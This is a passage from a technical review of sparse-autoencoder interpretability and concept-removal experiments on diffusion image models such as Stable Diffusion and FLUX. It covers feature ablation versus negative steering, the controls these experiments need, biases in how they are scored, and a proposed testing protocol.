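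When a concept has several sources, setting a feature to zero can have a different effect from making its contribution negative. Suppose a bear appears whenever the total signal for "bear" is above 5. One feature contributes 4, and other parts of the network contribute 8. Setting the feature to zero lowers the total from 12 to 8, so the bear stays. Changing the feature's contribution to −8 lowers the total to 0, so the bear disappears, even though the model could have drawn it without that feature.

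| Result | After setting the feature to zero | After pushing it below zero |
|---|---|---|
| The concept disappears | The image depended on what the feature contributed | The direction can suppress the concept, whatever normally produces it |
| The concept remains | The rest of the network could produce the concept without the feature | The direction has little influence on the concept, or the push was too weak |

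SAeUron's benchmark scores come from negative multipliers, so they belong in the last column. They are good evidence that the features' directions affect the right concept, but much weaker evidence that the model needs those features to generate it.

The block deletions suggest how the two tests might differ. Objects stayed visible without anything that up.1.1 adds, so setting a few of its features to zero probably wouldn't remove them either. Deleting the style block, however, removed nearly all of the style. The comparison isn't exact, because SAeUron edits the activation as it leaves the block, and that activation may also carry information from earlier layers.

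The settings fit this pattern. For styles, the team used one feature per step and a multiplier of −1. For objects, the later version of the paper uses 1 to 30 features and multipliers from −5 to −30. For example, removing cats took one feature at −15, while removing waterfalls took 30 features at −30.

But the team chose these settings to score well, so they are not the smallest edits that would work. In the early version, which used about two features per object on average, the multiplier for waterfalls was only −1. The multiplier alone is also a poor measure of the edit's size, because the formula multiplies it by the feature's average activation. A multiplier of −1 is close to zeroing the feature if that average is 0.1, but not if it is 10.

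### Related, abstract and unfamiliar concepts

When SAeUron removed dogs, pictures of cats got worse, and removing cats also affected dogs. Cywiński and Deja traced this to feature 17704, which is active on the animals' heads and which the score selected for both animals during the first ten denoising steps. In later steps, the features selected for one animal were inactive or much weaker on the other. The early feature evidently contributes to something that cats and dogs share, so suppressing it cannot remove only one of them.

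The method also did poorly on abstract concepts. On the I2P prompts, an automatic detector flagged 46.9 per cent of the unedited images as inappropriate and 44.6 per cent of the edited ones. For hate, the share rose from 44.2 to 45.4 per cent. Cywiński and Deja suggest that the features correspond to visible things, such as cat ears or whiskers, while ideas like hate or harassment have no fixed appearance. A search for a "hate" feature may therefore find nothing suitable to remove.

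A third test used an SAE trained on only half of the 50 styles. Removal succeeded in 99.8 per cent of images for those styles, but in only 51 per cent for the others. The generator was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the SAE. A removal, like a search, can therefore fail because the SAE lacks a feature for the concept.

### Training the SAE to use one feature per concept

If one concept is spread over many features, an obvious remedy is to train the SAE to gather it in one place. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, started from an ordinary SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used SAeUron's score to find the best feature for each of the 20 objects and 50 styles. They then continued training with a longer loss:

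$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \beta\,(L_{\text{assign}} + \eta\,L_{\text{decor}}) + \lambda\,L_1$$

$L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction loss with its term for dead features. $L_{\text{decor}}$ penalises correlations between object features and style features, and $L_1$ penalises large activations in general. The important addition is

$$L_{\text{assign}} = -\log \sigma(v_c)$$

where $v_c$ is the value of the assigned feature before TopK, and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The SAE incurs this loss only when the prompt contains concept $c$. At $v_c = 0$ the loss is 0.69, and at $v_c = 3$ it is 0.05, so training pushes the assigned feature to become strongly active whenever the prompt mentions its concept.

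For flowers, this raised the highest feature score from 0.017 to 0.040, and one feature now stood out clearly from the rest. To remove an object, the team applied SAeUron's formula only to the feature assigned to that object.

| Object removal | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, run again by Cassano and colleagues | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

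The lead is clear in this comparison, but its size is uncertain because the new SAeUron scores differ from those that Cywiński and Deja reported. Using one feature per concept also reduced the number of settings the team had to try from 210 to 7.

The difference was larger when the team removed nine objects one after another, with SAEmnesia removing 92 per cent and SAeUron 64 per cent. But the two retention scores averaged only 61 per cent for SAEmnesia and 48 per cent for SAeUron, so both methods considerably damaged what should have stayed.

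SAEmnesia's multipliers were smaller in magnitude, averaging −6.6 compared with −21.3 for SAeUron, but its edits were not necessarily weaker. The formula multiplies $\gamma_c$ by the feature's current activation and by its average activation on the concept, and the new loss probably raised both.

Nudity was a harder case. Across the same set of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector found 743 exposed body parts without edits and 18 with SAeUron, which needed 205 features. SAEmnesia left 47 when it edited one feature and 9 when it edited two. The two-feature edit used a multiplier of −600, which is among the most extreme in these experiments and far from setting the features to zero.

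### Does the structure come from the generator or from training?

Cassano and colleagues left the generator's weights unchanged and retrained only the SAE. Their success shows that pushing along one direction is often enough to suppress an object, but it isn't evidence that Stable Diffusion stores flowers in a single unit, because they trained the SAE to represent flowers with a single feature.

The decoder direction of an assigned feature may not differ much from a dense direction, because reconstructing activations well probably moves it towards the average difference between activations with and without the concept. This is an inference from the loss, and comparing SAEmnesia with the subtraction of an ordinary dense direction would test it. Another control would assign a feature to an arbitrary group of prompts that have nothing visible in common. If pushing that feature down changed the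 group's images just as selectively, the neat match between features and concepts would come more from the autoencoder's training than from the generator.

Some structure in the generator seems to limit what training can impose. In the main version of SAEmnesia, the feature that cats and dogs share was still the most active one at ten denoising steps, the same number as in SAeUron. Two other fine-tuned versions removed the overlap but did worse on other measures. With one, the requested style was recognised only 58 per cent of the time after an object was removed, and the other removed only 67 per cent of the objects. When the team gave the supervised part of the loss too much weight, with $\beta = 10$, the model produced completely white images.

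El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, went further and fixed the dictionary's structure before training. They worked on the encoded prompts of Stable Diffusion 3.5, so their edits change the instruction and not the denoiser's own computation. Each concept, such as blond hair or holding a gun, has its own block of ten numbers. For a prompt that does not mention the concept, the block is zero. For prompts that do, the block always has the same learned values. There is no encoder, and training fits only the block values $Y$ and the decoder $W$, so that they reproduce the encoded prompts $X$:

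$$L = \lVert X - W\sigma(Y)\rVert$$

In this formula $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU.

The team removes the gun by setting its block to zero and decoding the rest. SAEmnesia's edits don't actually zero a single unit, although El Harzli and colleagues also describe them that way. The whole encoded prompt now comes from the listed concepts, and only the gun's block was reserved for the gun. So if the training has worked, the decoded prompt should resemble one that never mentioned a gun.

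The published evidence is also limited. Changing the hair colour worked in all of the more than 50 images the team inspected, but the team shows object removal in only a few example pictures. The team notes that edits sometimes change other parts of the image too.

Dictionaries trained without labels are better evidence of structure in the generator, because their training does not assign concepts to particular features. SAeUron's style features come from such a dictionary, although the test with half of the styles shows that the choice of training images also affects the dictionary. Xu and colleagues report that single features can suppress styles in diffusion transformers as well. They use the same unsupervised dictionaries as in their steering tests, but choose the features for this task.

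### Objects that survive removal

In RIEBench, deleted objects often reappeared outside the mask. SAeUron avoids this failure, probably in part because it has no fixed mask. It acts wherever a selected feature is active, at every step, so an object that starts to form elsewhere can trigger the edit again.

Cassano and colleagues also tried removing objects from SDXL Turbo images. An ordinary SAE of the kind Surkov and colleagues trained removed only 14 per cent of the target objects and kept 86 per cent of the others. SAEmnesia removed 64 per cent but kept only 45 per cent of the others. These scores are rough because the classifiers used for scoring were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, and the team calls them preliminary. Still, they suggest that the SAeUron results may not hold for other models.

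Objects may survive because of redundancy, meaning that several features or blocks can each supply the same object. Some of the evidence supports this. Objects remained visible without the entire up.1.1 block, so other blocks must carry much of the information needed to draw them. In the sloth picture, three features affected the same lights.

For individual features, though, redundancy is still a hypothesis, and there are other possible explanations. The SAE may have missed part of what the model uses to represent the object. Later blocks also receive the prompt at every step, so they may rebuild an object that an earlier edit removed.

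A more direct test would set two suspected bear features to zero, first one at a time and then together. If the bear still appears after each single removal but disappears after the joint one, either feature alone was enough to keep it in the image. Negative multipliers cannot show this, because a large enough one on either feature also cancels the other's contribution.

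## What can a steering experiment fail to show?

When someone adds a feature and tiger stripes appear, the added direction was enough to produce stripes in that picture. This doesn't show that the model itself uses the feature whenever it draws a tiger. A feature can look more important than it is if the experimenter adds it very strongly or chooses the strength after seeing the scores. An important feature can also look irrelevant if information bypasses the edited block.

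### An anime feature that needs a cartoon

The clearest case of a prompt-dependent effect comes from FLUX, a 12-billion-parameter diffusion transformer. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on its fast version, FLUX.1 Schnell. They mostly used images made in one step at 256 by 256 pixels and focused on layer 18, about halfway through the model's parameters. Their SAEs take as input the sum of all layer outputs up to that point, whereas those of Surkov and colleagues take only the change that one layer makes.

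At first, more than 99 per cent of the features died, with or without the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues had used against this problem. The SAEs still explained over 60 per cent of the variance, because most of the variance in FLUX's activations lies along a few dozen directions. The team therefore "whitened" the activations before training:

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{w_i^\top h - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

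Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th principal component, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations along it. After whitening, the activations vary equally in every direction, and fewer than 30 per cent of the features died. Rescaling each entry of the activation separately, without the principal components, worked about as well.

To steer the model, the team added a feature's decoder direction to a rectangular area of the image at layer 18. The result often resembled the images that activate the feature. But a feature for anime style worked only with the prompt "A cartoon" and had no effect with a prompt like "A person". In the published examples, the team steered only the first five of seven denoising steps, because steering all seven left noticeable artefacts. Subtracting features worked in some cases, but it removed only small details and needed much more complex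 prompts. The team gives no success rate for adding or subtracting features.

Shabalin and colleagues suspect that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it fits the image that earlier layers have begun to form. If so, the anime feature may affect what kind of cartoon the model produces, but not whether it produces one. A simpler explanation is that the prompt "A cartoon" already brings the model close to anime, so a small push is enough, while "A person" needs a larger one. Steering at higher strengths could help distinguish these explanations. A stronger push should eventually turn the person into an anime character if the simpler explanation is right, but should spoil the image first if the feature only affects the kind of cartoon.

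Surkov and colleagues may have avoided this problem in FLUX by using a stronger intervention, since they add the direction at every layer from 18 onwards and the additions accumulate. With ten layers and a strength of 3, the additions sum to a length of 30, ignoring how the layers respond to them, compared with 3 for a single addition at layer 18. The later layers also receive the direction again, even if some of them have started to cancel it. Their striking FLUX images are therefore compatible with the failure on "A person". A useful comparison would test the anime feature on both prompts, once with a single addition of length 30 and once with ten additions of length 3.

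A feature can play a causal role even if its effect depends on the prompt. A feature for suit buttons, for example, needs a jacket in the image. But an average over many prompts can hide this dependence. A feature that raises a score by 0.05 on every prompt has the same average effect as one that raises it by 0.25 on a fifth of the prompts and does nothing on the rest. Researchers should report results separately for prompts that fit the feature, prompts that leave its content open, and prompts that contradict it. D-Scope's benchmark comes closest to this, since half of its 1,000 prompts contradict the requested change.

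### Activations that ordinary prompts never produce

A model's later layers learned to process activations from ordinary generation. If an edit creates a very different activation, their response may show little about how they normally work.

Some of the edits are large. For each case in their steering benchmark, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths, from 5 to 150 per cent of the length of a typical activation. If the added direction is perpendicular to an activation of typical length, adding it at a strength of $\rho$ makes the activation $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ times as long and turns it by an angle of $\arctan\rho$.

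| Strength $\rho$ | Length compared with the original | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 3° |
| 0.15 | 1.01 | 9° |
| 0.50 | 1.12 | 27° |
| 1.50 | 1.80 | 56° |

At a steering strength of 0.05 the activation hardly changes, while at 1.50 the added vector is longer than the activation it modifies. The benchmark's averages use whichever strength scored best in each case, so they can mix small edits with drastic ones.

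The length of an edit is only part of the problem, as the uneven variance in FLUX makes clear. Suppose that activations have a standard deviation of 50 along one direction and 0.5 along another. A push of length 10 is then 0.2 standard deviations along the first, which is unremarkable, and 20 along the second, which ordinary prompts would practically never produce. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

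$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. Researchers could calculate $d$ for ordinary activations and check whether the values for edited activations fall in the same range. Both sets of activations should come from the same denoising step, because the length of FLUX's activations changes about tenfold during denoising. A vector of fixed length could therefore be a tenth as long as the activation at one step and just as long at another.

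None of these teams reports such a check for its main steering experiments, so the evidence of damage is indirect. Steering FLUX at all seven steps caused artefacts, and Tinaz and colleagues saw distorted pictures when they tried to move objects halfway through denoising. Both results would be expected if steering pushed activations outside the normal range. But a strong push within that range could also spoil a picture, for example by steering towards a book where the latent already contains a teacup.

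Many edited pictures look coherent, which suggests that the later layers handled the edit. This inference is reasonable for SDXL Turbo in one-step mode, where only the rest of a single pass follows the edit. It is less convincing for FLUX, because the two unsteered steps at the end may have repaired damage from steering the first five.

A better reply is to show that the effect appears at activations the feature reaches on ordinary prompts. Even then, adding tiger texture to a pirate's face creates an unusual combination of features. This is unavoidable when testing whether the feature can produce its content where the prompt does not call for it. Removing a feature's own contribution is a safer test of what the model normally does.

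### Routes around the edit

A weak effect also doesn't show that a feature is unimportant, because information may have bypassed the edit. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that this happens in Stable Diffusion 1.4 through two routes, the skip connections and the guidance pass that runs without the prompt. They list the skip connections as a limitation of their method.

If the skip connections also carry the bee signal, removing the bee features from the middle block would leave that signal in place, as with a bear that has several sources. Only steering the features far below zero could cancel it. This bypass could explain why removal fails and why only very large steering strengths work. It might also help explain why the readable features in mid.0 of SDXL Turbo have so little effect, since that block sits at the same point in the U-Net.

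The skip connections may make up for the loss when the middle block's bee features are removed. Experimenters could test this hypothesis by generating a second image from the same noise, without a bee in the prompt, and copying its skip activations into the first run. If removing the bee features then has a much larger effect on the bee than before, the skip connections were making up for the loss. The copied activations could remove the bee on their own, so the test also needs a run with the copied activations and no feature edit.

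The unprompted pass is easier to rule out, because it contributes nothing at a guidance factor of $s = 1$. If moving a bee still takes a very large strength at that setting, the unprompted pass is not the main reason such strength is needed. The pictures will be worse without guidance, so the comparison should use objects that the model still draws recognisably.

Diffusion transformers, which lack the U-Net's skip connections, may not solve the problem, though Tinaz and colleagues expect them to. In FLUX, image and text tokens attend to each other, and Shabalin and colleagues edited only image tokens, so the original prompt could still reach later layers through the text tokens. Image positions outside the edited rectangle also kept their information. This could explain why the team had difficulty removing anything larger than small details, though the direction may instead have been too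 weak or incomplete.

Bypass paths affect the interpretation of negative results much more than positive ones, because if a bee appears after an edit to one block, the edit's effect must have passed through that block.

### Would another direction have done the same?

Any strong enough steering edit changes the picture, and some changes will raise a score by accident. The obvious control is to repeat the edit with a random direction or an unrelated feature, keeping the vector length, mask and denoising steps the same. Most of the main experiments compare features with something other than these controls.

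| Experiment | What the researchers compared the features with |
|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues, feature transfer | Neurons and a dense direction |
| Surkov and colleagues, label scores | Random images |
| Shabalin and colleagues, steering FLUX | Nothing |
| Tinaz and colleagues, moving objects | The 25 per cent chance of landing in the right quarter |
| Xu and colleagues, steering benchmark | A dense direction, a changed prompt and another way of choosing the feature |
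| Xu and colleagues, style suppression | A feature chosen for a different style |

In the work of Surkov and colleagues, "random" is easy to misread as meaning a random direction of equal length. It refers to random images in their scores and, in one case study, to an arbitrary sample of learned features, each shown with its own effects.

Style suppression is the only experiment in the table that deliberately applies the wrong feature. Xu and colleagues chose one feature for each of ten styles, such as mosaic and watercolour. Their rule, much like SAeUron's, reverses the feature's activation wherever it is above a threshold. For each style they generated 40 images (eight kinds of object, with five seeds each) and checked how often a classifier no longer recognised the style. They then repeated the test with another style's feature, threshold and multiplier.

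| Images in which the classifier failed to recognise the style | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Feature for another style | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Feature for the target style | 53.8% | 44.0% |

The first row is calculated from the classifier's published accuracy on the unedited images. The large difference between the last two rows is good evidence that the effect depends on choosing the right feature. In both chosen configurations, the classifiers still recognised at least 90 per cent of the other styles and of the objects. But success varied greatly between styles. On SANA-Sprint the method suppressed mosaic strongly and neon lines hardly at all, while on Nitro-1-PixArt it did the reverse.

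The wrong feature did no better than no edit, probably because the rule acts only where its feature is unusually active. A watercolour feature is probably weak in a mosaic picture, so the rule may have left most of that picture unchanged. If so, the control compares a large edit with a very small one. It shows that the complete rule is selective, but not that the decoder direction matters more than the size of the edit. To separate the effects of direction and size, an experimenter could use the mosaic feature to set where and how strongly to edit, but apply the watercolour feature's direction.

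The choice of control direction also matters. In the 1,152 dimensions of these models, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{1152}$, or 0.03. A random push of length 10 therefore moves the activation by only about 0.3 along any particular feature. Such a push may have little effect on later layers, which makes a random direction a weak control. An unrelated feature from the same dictionary is a stronger control, because its direction at least comes from patterns in the model's activations.

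The most vivid examples are convincing even without either control, because an arbitrary vector seems unlikely to put tiger stripes exactly where someone has painted a mask. Small average gains are harder to interpret. When CLIP similarity rises by 0.007, as it did in the early style interventions on Stable Diffusion 1.4, we need to know how much it rises after adding an irrelevant vector of the same size.

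### Scores that flatter an edit

Even with a good control, a score can mismeasure what changed. While preparing their style test, Xu and colleagues found that the classifier released with the UnlearnCanvas benchmark recognised only 9.9 per cent of the styles in SANA-Sprint images and 9.5 per cent in Nitro-1-PixArt images. Without this check, they would have counted about 90 per cent of the styles as "removed" before editing any features. They trained a separate classifier for each model and kept only the ten styles that both classifiers recognised reliably.

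CLIP and SigLIP similarity each give one number for how well an image matches a description, and that number can rise for reasons other than the intended edit. The score for "red dress" may rise because the dress became red, or only because it became a slightly clearer dress. Subtracting the score for "dress" would help to tell these apart, as would having people compare the images without telling them which one contains the intended edit.

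Choosing the best strength for each case also biases the results upward. If an edit has no real effect and the change in score at each strength is noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average change is zero, but the highest of ten independent values is about 0.015 on average. This is close to the smallest average gain in the D-Scope benchmark, 0.014. The calculation overstates the problem because neighbouring strengths produce similar pictures, so their scores are not independent. But when every strong edit makes the score worse, the rule can select the weakest edit, which changes almost nothing, so failures count as roughly zero instead of as losses.

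The dense direction had the same advantage, so the bias matters more for the claim that features have any effect than for the comparison between methods. Xu and colleagues could remove much of this bias with the images they already have. They ran every case with three random seeds, so they could choose the strength using two seeds and report the result on the third. They made a similar choice in their style results, where they tested 15 dictionaries for each model and highlighted the one with the strongest suppression among those that preserved enough of the other content.

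Surkov and colleagues filtered the RIEBench examples by hand, based on the original images and masks, before comparing any methods. The selection therefore doesn't obviously favour features over neurons.

Measures of readability are even weaker evidence about causes. Shabalin and colleagues showed Gemini 2.0 Flash images with a feature's active regions painted blue and asked it for a description. The same model then judged whether other images fitted the description. SAE features generally scored higher than neurons, but a few neurons scored extremely well. The team considers those neurons "likely causally relevant" because they were active on continuous, meaningful parts of the picture. No intervention on the neurons supports this, though it is a reasonable guess to test next.

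### Would another dictionary contain the same feature?

A feature that passes all these tests is still one column in one dictionary, and another dictionary can often split the same activations differently.

Take an invented activation with two entries, the first for "red" and the second for "dress". A red dress has the activation $(1, 1)$. One dictionary describes it with two features:

$$(1,1) = 1\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(0,1)$$

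Another has a single feature for red dresses, with a decoder direction of length one:

$$(1,1) = 1.41\cdot(0.71,\ 0.71)$$

Both reconstructions are accurate apart from rounding. Removing the "red" feature from the first leaves $(0, 1)$, a dress of no particular colour, while removing the "red dress" feature from the second leaves nothing. An experimenter would therefore draw different conclusions about the model's parts, even though the model is the same in both cases. A limit on the number of active features favours the second dictionary, which needs only one.

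In *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the random seed used in training can change which features an SAE learns. Xu and colleagues cite this paper, but they trained each of their 150 SAEs with a single seed, so their results don't show how many features would reappear with a different seed.

There is some evidence from an image model that the method of building a dictionary affects what its features stand for. Besides SAEs, Shabalin and colleagues tried Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), which builds its dictionary from recorded activations instead of learning new directions. It adds an activation whenever the dictionary reconstructs it badly. On FLUX, ITDA was about as readable as the SAE, but its features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's stood for more concrete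 objects such as hats and faces. Someone who looked at only one dictionary could get the wrong idea of what layer 18 represents.

Despite this objection, a successful intervention supports a weaker claim. If adding a direction makes a dress red, that is a fact about the model, whichever SAE supplied the direction. Claiming that the model has a separate unit for red requires more evidence, such as finding a similar direction with a similar effect in independently trained SAEs.

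The readable features may also not come from anything the model has learned. *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) raises this possibility. A randomly initialised network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input, so an SAE can pick up regularities in the data itself. Shabalin and colleagues mention this work and warn that their own labelling procedure may respond to simple properties of an image, such as colour.

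Steering experiments are the best answer to this objection. A denoiser with random weights cannot draw an anime character, so no direction in its activations could make one appear. If steering a feature reliably produces its content in a trained model, the later layers must have learned to use that feature's direction. The objection is therefore much weaker for successful interventions than for labels and heat maps, where it is still serious.

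It probably also matters less for dictionaries trained on one-step images, because the denoiser's input is then pure noise and a prompt, with no picture for a random network to copy. A feature that is active exactly where a hat will appear depends on something the network has computed. This is less certain for colour features, because the starting noise may influence which colours appear where.

### A protocol that would meet these objections

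The tiger-texture feature in block up.0.1 of SDXL Turbo would be a good first candidate, because the model can generate an image in one step without guidance. The numbers below are suggestions.

1. **Check that the feature recurs.** Train three SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. Look for a decoder direction in each of the other two that has a dot product of at least 0.8 with the tiger direction. To check the label, train another SAE on a copy of the denoiser with random weights, using the same noise and prompts, and compare its features with the same finished images.

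2. **Fix the prediction and the prompts.** Write 120 prompts. Forty ask for a tiger, forty for an animal without mentioning its coat, and forty for an animal with a conflicting pattern, such as spots. Use five seeds for each. Set aside half of the prompts for choosing the settings, which leaves 300 images for the actual test.

3. **Start with ordinary activations.** On tiger images, remove the feature's own contribution, with $\beta = -1$. On the other images, add the feature to the animal's body at its average activation on tigers. Test stronger edits afterwards and report them separately. For every edit, compare the Mahalanobis distance of the edited activations with the normal range.

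4. **Repeat every edit with other directions.** Use 99 unrelated features that are active about as often, and 99 random directions that follow the covariance of real activations. Give each control the same length as the tiger edit at every position. If $\hat\tau$ is the tiger feature's average effect in the predicted direction and $\hat\tau_j$ is the effect of unrelated feature $j$, the chance of doing this well without any special connection to tigers is roughly

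$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \hat\tau_j \ge \hat\tau\}}{1 + 99}$$

5. **Look for other routes.** If the stripes survive removal, remove the matching features from all four blocks, one block at a time and then together. Repeat the removal with skip activations copied from a run that has the same noise and no tiger in its prompt. In a model with guidance, also repeat it at $s = 1$.

6. **Separate choosing from reporting.** Choose any free settings with one image-text model on the first half of the prompts. Report results on the second half with a different model, after checking that it recognises tiger texture in unedited images. Have people compare edited and control images in random order without knowing which is which. Give the results for each group of prompts, along with the change outside the animal.

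Testing each edit on all 300 test images requires generating about 60,000 images, nearly all of them for the controls. That is 4 per cent of the 1.5 million images that Surkov and colleagues generated to train their SAEs.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Removing the feature's own contribution reduces the stripes more than the controls do | The model relied on this contribution in those images |
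| Removal does little, but adding the feature at an ordinary activation produces stripes | The direction is enough to produce stripes, and the model has other ways to draw them |
| Only pushes far outside the normal range work | The direction can steer the model, but its normal role is unknown |
| The edit works, but other dictionaries have no matching feature | The direction matters, but the model may not treat it as a separate unit |
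| The tiger feature does no better than unrelated features, even after the tests for other routes | There is no evidence that this feature contributes to stripes at this block |
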